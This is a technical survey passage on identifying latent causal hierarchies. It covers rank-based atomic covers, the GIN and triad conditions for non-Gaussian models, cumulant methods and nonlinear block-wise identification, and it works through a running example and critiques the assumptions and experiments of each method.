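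Some latent variables share so many children that ranks can detect them only as a group. Huang and colleagues call such a group a latent atomic cover. A group of k latent variables is one if it meets three requirements:

- Its pure children have an effective cardinality of at least k+1.
- It has k+1 other neighbours.
- It does not split into two smaller groups that both meet the first two requirements and together account for all its pure children.

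Effective cardinality corrects for children that carry the same information. Suppose the pair {P, Q} has four pure children, but two of them depend on P alone. Those two count as one child, so the effective cardinality is 3. In general, the effective cardinality of a group of latent variables is the size of the largest set of its pure children that contains no overfull subset. A subset is overfull if it has more members than parents and its parents are only some of the variables in the group.

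The theorem then needs three conditions on the graph.

1. Every latent variable belongs to at least one atomic cover.
2. If two covers have pure descendants in common, one cover contains the other or lies among its pure descendants. This excludes, for example, the covers {P, Q} and {Q, R} with a shared child.
3. If a cover of size k lies between two other covers and is not a collider there, it has 2k further neighbours.

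The theorem also assumes rank faithfulness.

### Observed stand-ins for latent variables

Working upwards requires ranks that involve latent variables, such as the rank of {L1, L2} against {L3, L4}. The algorithm computes them from observed descendants. Let A and B be two groups of latent variables with observed pure children X_A and X_B. Then X_A = Λ_A·A + noise, where Λ_A is the matrix of coefficients, and likewise for B. The noise terms add nothing to the covariances between the two sides, so

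Σ(X_A, X_B) = Λ_A · Σ(A, B) · Λ_Bᵀ.

If Λ_A and Λ_B each have linearly independent columns, these multiplications leave the rank unchanged. In the running example, the covariances between {L1, L2} and {L3, L4} are all 0.64, and those between {X1, ..., X6} and {X7, ..., X12} are all 0.5184, so both blocks have rank 1.

The substitution fails when a group has too few children. A pair of latent variables with one child contributes only one row, so the rank cannot reach 2. Dong and colleagues require the covariance block between a group and its chosen pure children to have rank equal to the size of the group. When the children are also latent, the algorithm uses their observed pure descendants instead.

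### Phase one: finding clusters

The algorithm begins with k = 1 and tests each pair of observed variables against the other ten. Of the 66 pairs in the running example, only the 12 whose two variables belong to the same cluster give rank 1. The pairs {X1, X2}, {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} overlap, so the algorithm merges them and places a latent variable, L1, above all three variables. It finds L2, L3 and L4 in the same way.

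These four replace the twelve observed variables in the search. The pair {L1, L2} has rank 1 against {L3, L4}, as do the other pairings, so the algorithm groups all four under a new latent variable, G. The phase ends because only G is left.

In other graphs, the search may find no group of k+1 variables with rank k. It then increases k by one, and it returns to k = 1 after each discovery. This order prevents the common mistake of clustering variables that have different parents. For example, X1 and X2 have one parent and X4 has another, but {X1, X2, X4} has rank 2 against the other nine variables, as three children of a pair of latent variables would. By the time the algorithm looks for pairs of latent variables, it has already found L1 and no longer treats {X1, X2, X4} as a new cluster.

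The computation required rises steeply with k, the size of the largest cover, because the search has to check every group of k+1 variables. With 100 observed variables and a cover of three, there are 3.9 million groups of four at the bottom level.

### Phase two: repairing false clusters

Starting with small k does not prevent every error, because the search can reach a false cluster and the true clusters it depends on at the same k. In a graph adapted from a smaller example by Huang and colleagues, a root R has four children: the latent variables M1, M2 and M3 and the observed variable Y0. Each Mi causes one observed variable, Yi, and a trio of latent variables, Ti. All three members of a trio cause the same seven observed variables.

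The search finds nothing at k = 1 or k = 2. At k = 3 it correctly finds the seven children of each trio, but it also groups Y0 to Y3 together.

| Group | Rank against all other observed variables | Latent variables that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Any four of the seven children of T1 | 3 | the trio T1 |
| Y0, Y1, Y2, Y3 | 3 | M1, M2, M3 |
| Y1 and all seven children of T1 | 1 | M1 |

The second row looks just like the first, so the algorithm places three latent variables above Y0 to Y3, although these four variables have four different parents. Huang and colleagues call such a group a bond set, meaning that the smallest set of latent variables that separates it from the rest of the data also separates the rest into unconnected parts. Here that smallest set is M1, M2 and M3, and removing them disconnects the three sets of seven from one another. They prove that bond sets are the only source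 of false clusters in phase one.

The algorithm can't determine which of its clusters are bond sets, so it re-examines all the covers, starting at the top. It removes a cover and its parents, then repeats the cluster search on the cover's children, siblings and grandparents. This works because the search can now use T1, T2 and T3, which it had not yet found when it grouped Y0 to Y3. The third row shows that Y1 and T1 together have rank 1 against everything else, so a single latent variable, M1, must be above them. The search finds M2 and M3 in the same way. {M1, M2} then has rank 1 against {M3, Y0}, so the search also finds R.

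In the running example, phase two changes nothing. The algorithm removes L1 and G, searches again among X1, X2, X3, L2, L3 and L4, and finds the clusters {X1, X2, X3} and {L2, L3, L4}. Joining the parents of these two clusters restores the original connections.

### Phase three: testing edges and colliders

Placing L1 to L4 under G assumes that no arrows connect them directly. To test this for L1 and L2, the algorithm computes the rank of {L1, L3} against {L2, L4}. A direct arrow between L1 and L2 would give two treks that don't meet, one along that arrow and one from L3 through G to L4, so the rank would be 2. The actual rank is 1, so the algorithm removes the edge it provisionally drew between L1 and L2. The test needs another child of G in each set, which the third graph condition guarantees.

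A similar comparison finds colliders. Suppose L2 and L3 both caused another latent variable, L5, with three observed children. The rank of {L1, L2} against {L3, L4} would still be 1, since G blocks every trek between the two groups. Adding L5 to either group raises the rank to 2. If L5 joins the first group, for example, the trek from L5 to L3 does not meet the trek from L1 through G to L4. The algorithm therefore marks L5 as a collider and directs the arrows from L2 and L3 into it. Adding G to either group leaves the rank at 1, so G is not a collider.

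After finding the colliders, the algorithm applies Meek's rules, a standard method for directing further edges when the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle. The running example has no colliders, so the edges between G and L1 to L4 remain undirected, and the algorithm returns the equivalence class of five graphs.

### What the theorem recovers

Huang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the three phases recover the Markov equivalence class of a simplified version of the graph. The two simplifications leave every rank unchanged.

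The skeleton operator fills in missing arrows between a cover and its pure children. Suppose P and Q are independent, each with variance 1, and both cause Z1 to Z6. A second graph is the same except that it lacks the arrow from Q to Z1. Ranks cannot distinguish the two graphs, because a change of variables can remove the arrow. If Z1 = 0.3·P + 0.4·Q + noise in the first graph, let P′ = 0.6·P + 0.8·Q and Q′ = 0.8·P − 0.6·Q. These are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and Z1 = 0.5·P′ + noise. Z1 then depends on only one of the two latent variables, but the covariances of Z1 to Z6 are unchanged. This is the rotation problem of factor analysis again, confined to a single cover. The algorithm draws all twelve arrows in either case.

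If Z1 and Z2 depended on P alone, they would have rank 1 against the other four variables, and the algorithm would find P separately.

The minimal-graph operator removes levels that can't be detected from the ranks. It merges a cover into its parents if the two have the same size and the cover's children all belong to one further cover. (It also merges a cover whose siblings form a single cover.) Suppose G had a fifth child, M, whose only children were three latent variables, and these three shared seven observed children. Every trek from the seven to the other observed variables passes through both M and G, so G alone can block these treks. Blocking the treks among the seven takes the three latent variables below M, and using M would not reduce that number. Removing M and making G a direct cause of the three therefore leaves the ranks unchanged. The original branch has four levels, counting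 the observed variables, but the algorithm returns three.

The theorem therefore guarantees the number and position of the covers only in the merged graph, so the true hierarchy may be deeper than the recovered one. The first two graph conditions are enough for this guarantee, and the third is needed only to recover the edges and colliders.

### Observed variables that cause others

In many datasets, observed variables influence one another directly. For example, the answer to one questionnaire item may affect the answer to the next. Huang and colleagues exclude such direct effects, but in Dong and colleagues' Rank-based Latent Causal Discovery (RLCD), an observed variable can cause other observed variables and even latent ones.

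The main change is that a cover may contain observed variables. Let an observed variable W and a latent variable H be the parents of Z1, Z2 and Z3. W goes on both sides of the block, whose rows are Z1, Z2 and W and whose columns are W, Z3 and the remaining variables. The block has rank 2 instead of 3. W accounts for one of the two, so exactly one latent variable must account for the other. Observed members also reduce the number of children a cover needs. A cover of k variables, t of them observed, needs at least k+1−t variables among its pure children and at least k+1−t among its other neighbours.

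RLCD first tests the observed variables for conditional independence, using rank tests. It keeps an edge between two variables if no set of other observed variables makes them independent. A latent variable leaves a group of observed variables that all have edges to one another. RLCD therefore collects such groups of three or more, combines those that share at least two variables, and looks for latent variables only there. The cluster search and the repair of false clusters then proceed much as before.

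Colliders cause more trouble in this wider class because they can lower a rank even where there is no cluster. RLCD therefore rejects a candidate group if part of it already has too low a rank. Its guarantee also requires that no latent variable belongs to a triangle, which is three variables all joined to one another. This rules out the graph in which G went undetected when there were only three clusters.

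A further condition requires that the number of colliders between two covers, plus the number of variables needed to separate the covers, be at least the covers' total size. L5 meets the minimum because there is one collider, G alone separates L2 from L3, and the two covers have one member each. If L2 and L3 had no common cause, the sum would be 1 instead of the required 2. Dong and colleagues describe an additional check that makes this condition unnecessary, but it takes too much computation for large problems.

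When these conditions hold, RLCD recovers a Markov equivalence class after the two simplifications, as Huang and colleagues' algorithm does. If there are no latent variables, its output matches that of the PC algorithm, a standard method based on conditional independence. If there are latent variables but no edges between observed ones, its output matches that of Huang and colleagues' method.

Dong and colleagues applied RLCD to responses from nearly 20,000 people to a personality questionnaire that measures five traits with ten items each. Most items for the same trait ended up in the same cluster, which is informative because RLCD was not given the item groupings. The graph also contains arrows between individual items and between latent variables, but there is no known answer to compare these with. The directions between latent variables come partly from a second method that uses non-Gaussian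 noise.

RLCD has since been used in larger systems. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to five questionnaires to find latent variables, then has a language model name them from their place in the graph and the names of a few known items. The names were as accurate with the discovered graph as with the documented one. This is encouraging evidence for the clusters, but the model could name a variable correctly even if some arrows were wrong.

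### Trees and newer variants

The running example is a latent tree, a simpler and older class of model in which exactly one path connects any two variables. Huang and colleagues attribute the result that such trees are identifiable to Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and they compare their method with a tree-learning algorithm by Choi, Tan and colleagues (2011).

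A linear tree is easier to recover because only one path connects any two variables, and the correlations along that path multiply. Taking the negative logarithm of each correlation turns the products into sums, so the results can be treated as distances that add along the path. In the running example, the distance from X1 to L1 is 0.105 and the distance from L1 to G is 0.223. Up to rounding, X1 is 0.211 from X2 and 0.657 from X4. Two observed variables have the same parent if the difference between their distances to a third variable is the same for every third variable. Once a second path connects two variables, their covariance becomes a sum over several treks, and distances no longer add along a path. Ranks still work because they depend on how many variables are needed to block the treks, regardless of the number of treks.

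More recent work keeps much of this framework and changes the search or the kind of rank. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) adopts the same atomic covers and RLCD's condition on colliders, and explicitly rules out triangles. Score-based methods compare whole graphs by how well they fit the data, so no single early test determines the clusters for the rest of the search. According to the overview *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), these methods now include exact searches and continuous optimisation.

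For nonlinear models, *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* replaces the covariance block with a matrix of second derivatives of the observed variables' log-density, taken across the two groups. Existing cluster searches can use this matrix's rank instead of the covariance rank. The paper also describes a 2025 method that finds separating latent variables from another matrix of derivatives, which measures how the expected values of some observed variables change with the values of others.

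## Using non-Gaussian noise to direct the edges between latent variables

Rank methods return an equivalence class because they use only covariances, and an arrow in either direction often fits these equally well. Suppose, in a smaller graph than the running example, that L1 causes L2, with L2 = L1 + ε. L1 has observed children X1 and X2, and L2 has observed children X3 and X4. All coefficients are 1, and L1, ε and the observed variables' noise terms e1 to e4 each have variance 1.

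Suppose first that the data included L1 and L2. We can rewrite the equation between them as L1 = ½·L2 + δ, where δ = ½·L1 − ½·ε. The covariance of δ and L2 is ½ − ½ = 0, so a model in which L2 causes L1, with δ as the noise, has the same covariances as the true one.

But a structural equation needs noise that is independent of the cause, which is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. If L1 and ε are Gaussian, δ and L2 are independent, so both directions are valid. If L1 and ε are uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, the reversed model fails because the range of δ depends on L2. When L2 is 0, δ can be anything from −1.73 to 1.73. When L2 is 3, L1 and ε must both be large, so δ lies between −0.23 and 0.23.

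The Darmois–Skitovich theorem (1953) extends this beyond uniform distributions. Let s1, ..., sp be independent variables, and let A = α1s1 + ... + αpsp and B = β1s1 + ... + βpsp. If A and B are independent, then every si with nonzero coefficients in both sums is Gaussian. Two such sums that share even one non-Gaussian variable are therefore dependent, even if they are uncorrelated.

If L1 and L2 were observed, a researcher could find the direction of the edge between them by regressing each on the other and checking which residual is independent of the predictor. The same test fails on their observed children. Regressing X3 on X1 gives a coefficient of ½ and the residual ½·L1 + ε + e3 − ½·e1, which depends on X1 because both contain L1 and e1. Regressing X1 on X3 also leaves a dependent residual, so neither direction passes the test.

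### The GIN condition

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, avoid this problem by using a separate observed variable to choose the coefficients. Let Y and Z be two groups of observed variables. The researcher finds a nonzero vector ω with ωᵀE[YZᵀ] = 0, which makes the combination ωᵀY uncorrelated with every variable in Z. The pair (Z, Y) satisfies the generalized independent noise (GIN) condition if ωᵀY is also independent of Z.

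In the small graph, let Y = (X2, X3) and Z = X1. X2 and X3 each have covariance 1 with X1, so ω = (1, −1) and the combination is X2 − X3 = e2 − ε − e3. L1 cancels, and none of the remaining terms appear in X1 = L1 + e1, so the GIN condition holds for any noise distribution.

Now take Y = (X4, X1) and Z = X3. The covariances with X3 are 2 and 1, so ω = (1, −2), and

X4 − 2X1 = −L1 + ε + e4 − 2e1,
X3 = L1 + ε + e3.

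L1 contributes −1 to the covariance and ε contributes +1, so the two expressions are uncorrelated. But both expressions contain L1 and ε, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem they are dependent unless L1 and ε are both Gaussian.

If L2 caused L1 instead, the first test would fail and the second would pass. The results therefore show that L1 causes L2, provided that no other latent variable causes both. The non-Gaussianity only has to come from L1 and ε. *Causal Discovery with Multi-Domain LiNGAM for Latent Factors* (2020) relies on this in a model where the noise in the observed variables is Gaussian.

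Treks explain why GIN can determine a direction that ranks cannot. For a rank constraint, the blocking variables may lie on either side of a trek. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows that for GIN they must all lie on the side that leads to Y, and there must be fewer of them than variables in Y. In the first test, L1 alone meets this requirement. In the second, blocking the trek X3 ← L2 → X4 requires L2. But L2 lies on the X3 side of X3 ← L2 ← L1 → X1, so blocking that trek requires L1 as well. This makes two blocking variables, and GIN allows only one because Y has two variables.

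The same condition can be used to cluster observed variables by latent parent. For example, X1 − X2 equals e1 − e2, which is independent of X3 and X4, so X1 and X2 have the same latent parent. In general, this method needs 2k pure children for a set of k latent variables with the same observed children, while tetrad methods need 2k + 1. Xie and colleagues simulated data from the small graph with strongly non-Gaussian noise. Their GIN search found both latent variables in all ten runs at each sample size, whereas FOFC, which needs three children per latent variable, never found either.

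After finding the clusters, the algorithm looks for a latent variable that comes before all the others. To find the next one, it adds half of that variable's observed children to Y and the other half to Z, so that ω can also cancel its influence. The algorithm repeats this until it has ordered all the clusters.

Both tests on the small graph are also examples of the triad condition, which Ruichu Cai and others published in 2019. A triad test has two variables in Y and one in Z, so it can cancel only one latent variable. GIN allows larger groups and can therefore handle observed variables with several latent parents.

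Xie and colleagues also applied their 2020 algorithm to a survey of teacher burnout with 28 observed variables. It found six clusters, several of which match concepts the survey was designed to measure, such as classroom climate and peer support. It placed role conflict and decision-making first in the causal order and personal accomplishment in the last cluster, which broadly agrees with the original researcher's conclusions. But the last cluster has three latent variables behind only three observed ones, and the method's assumptions require six, so the theorem doesn't support that part of the result.

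### From clusters to a hierarchy

In the 2020 model, every latent variable needs observed children. *Identification of Linear Non-Gaussian Latent Hierarchical Structure* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. Its model is linear and faithful, all noise terms are continuous, non-Gaussian and independent, and observed variables have no children. Each latent variable must have at least three neighbours and at least two pure children, which may themselves be latent.

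The search starts with the observed variables as its active set and repeats three steps:

1. It looks for clusters by testing whether a combination of two active variables is independent of the active variables outside the cluster.
2. It merges clusters with the same parent and adds a new latent variable above them, unless it found that parent in an earlier round.
3. It replaces the clustered variables in the active set with their new parent.

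When a test involves a latent variable, an observed descendant takes its place, as in the rank-based search.

In the running example, the first round finds the four clusters. In the second round, X1 and X4 can substitute for L1 and L2. Their covariances with X7 and X10 are all 0.5184, so ω = (1, −1). G enters both X1 and X4 with coefficient 0.72, so it cancels in X1 − X4, leaving only noise that is independent of X7 and X10. Every other pair among the four latent variables passes the same test, so the algorithm places all four under G.

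These tests can also tell apart the five graphs that ranks could not. Suppose L1 were at the top, with G = 0.8·L1 + g, where g is the noise term. The covariances would be the same, so the test would still use X1 − X4. But L1 now enters X1 with coefficient 0.9 and X4 with coefficient 0.576. The difference contains 0.324·L1 − 0.72·g, while X7 contains 0.576·L1 + 0.72·g. The difference and X7 are uncorrelated, but they are dependent if either L1 or g is non-Gaussian. Finding them independent therefore rules out L1 as the top variable, and similar tests rule out L2, L3 and L4.

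Non-Gaussian noise also reveals G when L4 and its children are missing. In that case, ranks cannot distinguish G from a triangle in which L1 causes L2 and both cause L3. With G present, X1 − X4 is independent of X7. In the triangle, X1 − X4 and X7 are dependent because both contain L1 and the noise in L2. Three neighbours are therefore enough here, whereas Huang and colleagues' rank conditions require four.

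Suppose L1 also had an arrow to L2, forming a triangle with their common parent G. To find this arrow's direction, the algorithm has to cancel G as well. It can take Y = (X1, X4, X7) and Z = (X2, X10), where X7 and X10 carry information about G through L3 and L4. This pair satisfies GIN, but the corresponding pair for the opposite direction, Y = (X4, X1, X7) and Z = (X5, X10), does not. After ordering the latent variables this way, the algorithm uses rank tests to remove unnecessary arrows.

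With unlimited data, the procedure recovers the whole graph, including the directions of its edges. Kong and colleagues point out that its treatment of triangles depends heavily on linear functions, non-Gaussian noise and the required neighbours.

The 2022 search assumes that each cluster has a single common latent parent. Xie and colleagues extend it to groups of latent parents in a 2023 paper (journal version 2024). A group of k latent parents needs 2k pure children and at least one other neighbour. A group of three therefore needs six pure children and at least one other neighbour, whereas the rank conditions require four pure children and four other neighbours, so neither requirement is always easier to meet. GIN can't recover the causal order within a group, so if P and Q form one group, it can't determine whether P causes Q.

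### Direct effects between observed variables

GIN can detect arrows between observed variables if Y and Z overlap. Suppose one latent variable causes X1 to X4, and X3 also causes X4. With Y = (X2, X3, X4), the GIN condition holds for Z = (X1, X3) but not for Z = (X1, X4), which shows that the arrow runs from X3 to X4. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023) suggests first using ordinary regression residuals to check that variables share a latent cause rather than affect one another directly, then applying GIN to the latent structure.

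Such arrows still make clustering harder. If three variables have the same latent parent and every pair of them is joined by an arrow, no pair passes the triad test, so a method based only on that test would give each variable its own latent parent. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (Cai, Gao and Hara, 2025) merges these split clusters using higher-order cumulants, which contain more information than covariances.

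Cumulants are a sequence of such statistics. The second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For four variables with mean 0, the fourth-order cumulant is

cum(A, B, C, D) = E[ABCD] − E[AB]E[CD] − E[AC]E[BD] − E[AD]E[BC].

For Gaussian variables, every cumulant above the second order is 0. In a linear model, each independent source contributes to a joint cumulant its own cumulant multiplied by its coefficients in the variables involved, so a source missing from even one of those variables contributes nothing.

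This lets us estimate the effect of a latent variable from just two observed variables. In the small graph, let the coefficient from L1 to L2 be a instead of 1, and let κ be the fourth-order cumulant of L1. X1 and X3 share only L1, so cum(X3, X3, X1, X1) = a²κ and cum(X3, X1, X1, X1) = aκ. The ratio of the first to the second is a, and subtracting a·X1 from X3 removes L1.

Cumulants can also show which latent variable comes first. Suppose again that a = 1, and that L1 and ε are uniform, each with fourth-order cumulant −1.2. X1 shares L1 with both X2 and X3, so its shared part has cumulant −1.2 in both cases. X3 shares L1 with X1, but it shares L1 + ε with X4, and that sum has cumulant −2.4. Because the shared part of X3 depends on which variable it is paired with, L2 cannot be the first latent variable.

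The algorithm begins with triad clusters and uses the ranks of cumulant matrices to find which observed variables affect others. It then looks for the first latent variable. If it finds several with the same cumulants, it treats them as one and merges their clusters. After removing that variable's influence, it looks for the next. In a final pass from the bottom up, it determines which latent variables have direct arrows between them.

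Cai and colleagues compare this with an earlier method, ReLVLiNGAM, which also finds the number of latent variables from cumulants but treats those variables as independent of one another. They argue that causal links between latent variables produce the special coefficient values for which ReLVLiNGAM's guarantee fails.

Their own guarantee requires each observed variable to have one latent parent and allows no direct causal paths between clusters. It also requires every latent variable to have at least one observed child, which excludes G in the running example. The method therefore suits causal relations among measured concepts, not hierarchies with purely latent upper levels.

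### Where the independence tests fail

If the noise is Gaussian, every GIN test passes, including the one for the wrong direction. Noise that is nearly Gaussian causes the same error in finite samples. Finding the correct direction in the small graph requires detecting the dependence between X4 − 2X1 and X3. If all the sources are uniform, the squares of these two expressions have a correlation of about −0.07, and a test based on that correlation would need about 1,500 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If each source were the sum of ten independent uniform terms, the correlation would be about −0.006 and the same test would need about 230,000 cases.

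Xie and colleagues defend the assumption of non-Gaussianity with Cramér's theorem. If a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian, every term must be Gaussian, so a single non-Gaussian term makes the sum non-Gaussian. This is a good argument against exact Gaussianity, but the sum can still be nearly Gaussian, as the sum of ten uniform terms is. The simulations in the 2023 paper use squared exponential noise, which is extremely far from Gaussian (its fourth-order cumulant is about 85 at variance 1). Their good results are therefore weak evidence that the method works when the noise is only slightly non-Gaussian.

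Nonlinearity also produces the opposite error, where the test for the true direction fails. Suppose L2 = L1 + 0.5·(L1² − 1) + ε, with L1 symmetric around 0. The covariances of X2 and X3 with X1 are still both 1, so the test still uses X2 − X3. The linear term in L1 cancels, but the squared term remains and makes the difference depend on X1. *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning* (2023) similarly concludes that the triad condition can determine the structure among latent variables in linear non-Gaussian models but not in nonlinear versions of those models.

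The tests also take a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear dependence by comparing the similarities between cases in one variable with those in another. In its standard form, it compares every pair of cases, so doubling the sample roughly quadruples the computation. In the running example, the first round alone takes 660 HSIC tests, because it tests each of 66 pairs of observed variables against ten others.

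Testing whether ωᵀY is independent of all of Z at once becomes less accurate as Z grows. The algorithm therefore tests each variable in Z separately and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. However, ωᵀY can be independent of each variable in Z without being independent of them jointly. Fisher's method also assumes independent p-values, but variables in Z with a common latent parent are strongly correlated, so the actual error rate can differ from the chosen one.

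Xie and colleagues (2023) use rank tests to find most of the clusters, because estimating covariances reliably takes far fewer cases than estimating higher-order statistics. They reserve GIN for finding clusters where Z has fewer variables than Y and for directing the edges between latent variables.

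## Nonlinear hierarchies recovered from what groups of variables share

The rank and GIN tests rely on linear equations, in which a latent variable's influence is a constant multiple of its value and can therefore cancel. Methods for nonlinear hierarchies instead use the fact that two groups of variables with a common cause both contain information about it.

Suppose two photographs show the same face under different lighting. If z is the face and s1 and s2 are the lighting conditions, the photographs are v1 = g1(z, s1) and v2 = g2(z, s2), where the functions are unknown and may be nonlinear. We can't separate the face from the lighting using one photograph alone, because nonlinear mixtures have infinitely many solutions. With both photographs, we can look for a quantity that has the same value when computed from either one, so that a(v1) = b(v2) for every pair. If only the first lighting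 changes, v2 stays the same, so b(v2) and a(v1) do too. The quantity therefore does not depend on s1, and by the same argument it does not depend on s2. If each photograph determines the face, the most detailed quantity of this kind does as well, so it equals h(z) for some invertible function h. This recovery is called block-wise because h may mix the coordinates of z.

Von Kügelgen and others (2021) and Lyu and others (2022) proved theorems for models of this kind. According to Kong and colleagues, both theorems require each view to determine its own inputs. The 2021 theorem also requires g1 and g2 to be the same function, and the 2022 theorem requires z to be independent of s2.

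### When neither view is enough

Kong and colleagues require only that the two views together determine z. Suppose two thermometers are accurate, except that one shows 0 for every temperature below zero and the other shows 0 for every temperature above zero. Neither reading determines the temperature on its own, but their sum does. The argument about photographs no longer works, because the only information the two readings share is which side of zero the temperature is on.

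Their theorem concerns what they call the basis model. It has the same two equations, with s1 independent of z and s2, while z and s2 may depend on each other. A researcher fits a model of this form, with its own ẑ, ŝ1 and ŝ2, until it reproduces the joint distribution of v1 and v2. The theorem states that ẑ is then an invertible function of z, under three conditions:

- **Joint invertibility.** v1 and v2 together determine z, s1 and s2, and the functions in both directions are differentiable.
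- **Edge connectivity.** Every coordinate of z affects at least one coordinate of v1 and at least one of v2. A coordinate that affected only v1 would belong in s1.
- **Subspace span.** The effects of the latent coordinates on each observed coordinate vary enough that they cannot cancel.

The proof shows that z is a function of ẑ only. If some coordinate of z depended on ŝ1, then ŝ1 would also affect v2, because edge connectivity guarantees that this coordinate affects v2. But the fitted model computes v2 from ẑ and ŝ2 alone. So z cannot depend on ŝ1, unless ŝ1 also affects v2 through s2 and the two effects cancel. The same argument applied to v1 shows that z does not depend on ŝ2.

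The subspace-span condition has to rule out fitted models in which errors in the latent variables cancel. If v2 = z + s2, a fitted model could use ẑ = z + s1 and ŝ2 = s2 − s1, which also add up to v2. If instead v2 = z + exp(s2), the derivative of v2 with respect to z is always 1, but the derivative with respect to s2 is 1 at s2 = 0 and about 2.72 at s2 = 1. Small changes in z and s2 that cancel at one of these points therefore don't cancel at the other.

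A pair of changes that varies from point to point could still cancel. For example, when s1 is negative, ŝ2 = log(exp(s2) − s1) restores the cancellation. The condition's second half therefore requires one fixed pattern of changes to be compatible with the fitted model at all the points used. This half depends on the fitted model as well as the true one, so a researcher could not verify it even knowing exactly how the data arose. In these two examples, the independence of ŝ1 would also exclude the false solution, but the proof does not use that independence.

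To test the theorem, Kong and colleagues simulated data in which v1 received only the positive parts of z and v2 only the negative parts, like the two thermometers. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true z that ẑ predicts.

| Coordinates in z, s1 and s2 | R² with joint invertibility | R² with separate invertibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 0.90 | not applicable |
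| 4, 4, 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 4, 4, 6 | 0.83 | not applicable |

Each figure is an average over 30 random seeds. The simulation violates separate invertibility by design, so the gap measures how much worse recovery is when a method wrongly assumes it, not how often real data violate it. Recovery became decent above 5,000 samples and was best above 10,000.

### From one level to the next

Kong and colleagues apply the basis model to a hierarchy by taking one observed variable as v1 and all the others as v2. An observed variable is independent of the others given its parents, so the information it shares with them is the information in its parents, and s1 is that variable's own noise. In a nonlinear version of the running example, the ẑ fitted for X1 is an invertible function of L1.

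The algorithm repeats this step up the hierarchy, working on an active set that at first contains all the observed variables. Complications arise when the graph has a collider, as it does if L2 and L3 again cause a fifth variable, L5, with observed children X13 to X15.

1. In the first round, the algorithm fits 15 models, one for each observed variable. X1, X2 and X3 each yield a version of L1. These versions predict one another, so the algorithm keeps only one. It is left with estimates of L1 to L5. L1, L4 and L5 replace their children in the active set, but L2 and L3 have to wait, because the theorem does not allow one active variable to cause another.
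2. In the second round, the active set is L1, L4, L5 and X4 to X9. What L5 shares with the rest is L2 and L3 joined into one estimate. This estimate predicts the ones obtained from X4 and X7, but neither of those predicts it. The algorithm therefore splits it and draws arrows from L2 and L3 to L5. L2 and L3 now replace their children.
3. In the third round, L1 to L4 all yield the same parent, G.

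The algorithm tests whether L2 can move up by using L2 as v1 and the active variables other than X4 to X6 as v2. X13 to X15 still carry information about L2 via L5, so the shared part determines L2. This means L2 has a child outside the active set and cannot move up yet. The same test on L1 returns only G, which does not determine L1, so L1 can move up immediately.

Every latent variable in the graph must have at least two pure children, and no directed path may connect two siblings (variables that share a parent). The second condition excludes triangles, although Kong and colleagues sketch an extension that temporarily merges two of a triangle's three variables. Unlike the rank theorems, this result does not require further neighbours.

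The functions must be differentiable, satisfy edge connectivity between each latent variable and its children, and satisfy the subspace-span condition at every level. Every latent variable and noise term must also be a differentiable function of the observed variables. Under these conditions, the procedure provably recovers the graph and each latent variable up to an invertible map.

Kong and colleagues also claim that their theorem determines the direction of every edge, which is doubtful for graphs like the running example. Suppose we reverse the arrow between G and L1 and take G's percentile among cases with the same L1 as its new noise term. The observed distribution stays the same, so any algorithm would give the same answer for both graphs. The new graph also meets both structural conditions, and the new noise term is still a function of the observed variables, so the claim can hold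 only if the subspace-span condition excludes one of the graphs. The claim is more plausible for the arrows into L5, because reversing one of them changes which variables are independent.

### Latent variables without any uncertainty

The requirement that the observed variables determine everything else is hard to meet. The running example fails it because it has more independent sources of variation than observed variables. Any model in which every observed coordinate has its own noise fails for the same reason, since the latent variables add further sources.

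Adding more observed variables does not solve this, because each brings its own noise. With a thousand children of L1, we could estimate L1 very accurately but not exactly. The requirement is more plausible when each observed variable has many coordinates and little noise of its own, as when an image has thousands of pixels but varies in only a few ways. Kong and colleagues defend the requirement by saying that earlier work on nonlinear causal models universally assumes it, and that without it they cannot guarantee recovery of the latent values.

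In practice, their algorithm also has to replace the theorem's perfect prediction with a threshold on R². In a simulated graph with five observed variables, one of which had two parents, estimates from siblings predicted each other with R² between 0.83 and 0.86. The estimate from the variable with two parents predicted the others with R² between 0.86 and 0.90, but the others predicted that estimate with R² of only 0.52 to 0.55, as the theorem implies. A threshold of 0.6 separated the high scores from the low ones. But Kong and colleagues chose the threshold for each experiment after seeing the gap between scores, and in another simulated graph one pair of non-siblings scored 0.60.

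They also applied the algorithm to a personality questionnaire with about 19,500 responses per question, using six questions for each of five traits. At the first level, the algorithm only grouped questions about the same trait, and it left out some that did not join any cluster. Higher up, it placed conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism close together. The theorem does not cover this case, because answers on a five-point scale cannot determine a continuous trait. Dong and colleagues' linear method also mostly grouped such questions by trait, so the clusters are not evidence that the nonlinear functions helped.

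The digit experiment is a better test because the researchers built the hierarchy. They cropped each handwritten digit twice at random, then rotated each crop twice to obtain four views. An image network reduced each view to 64 numbers. Estimates from views of the same crop predicted each other with R² between 0.65 and 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for views of different crops, so the algorithm grouped the views correctly. But Kong and colleagues describe the algorithm as mainly a tool for their proof, and warn that its discrete search may not suit large datasets.

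### Counting latent variables with a Jacobian

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2025) aims to recover the graph but not the values of the latent variables, so it doesn't require the observed variables to determine the latent ones. It again counts the latent variables between two groups of variables, but replaces the covariance block with a Jacobian, a matrix of first derivatives.

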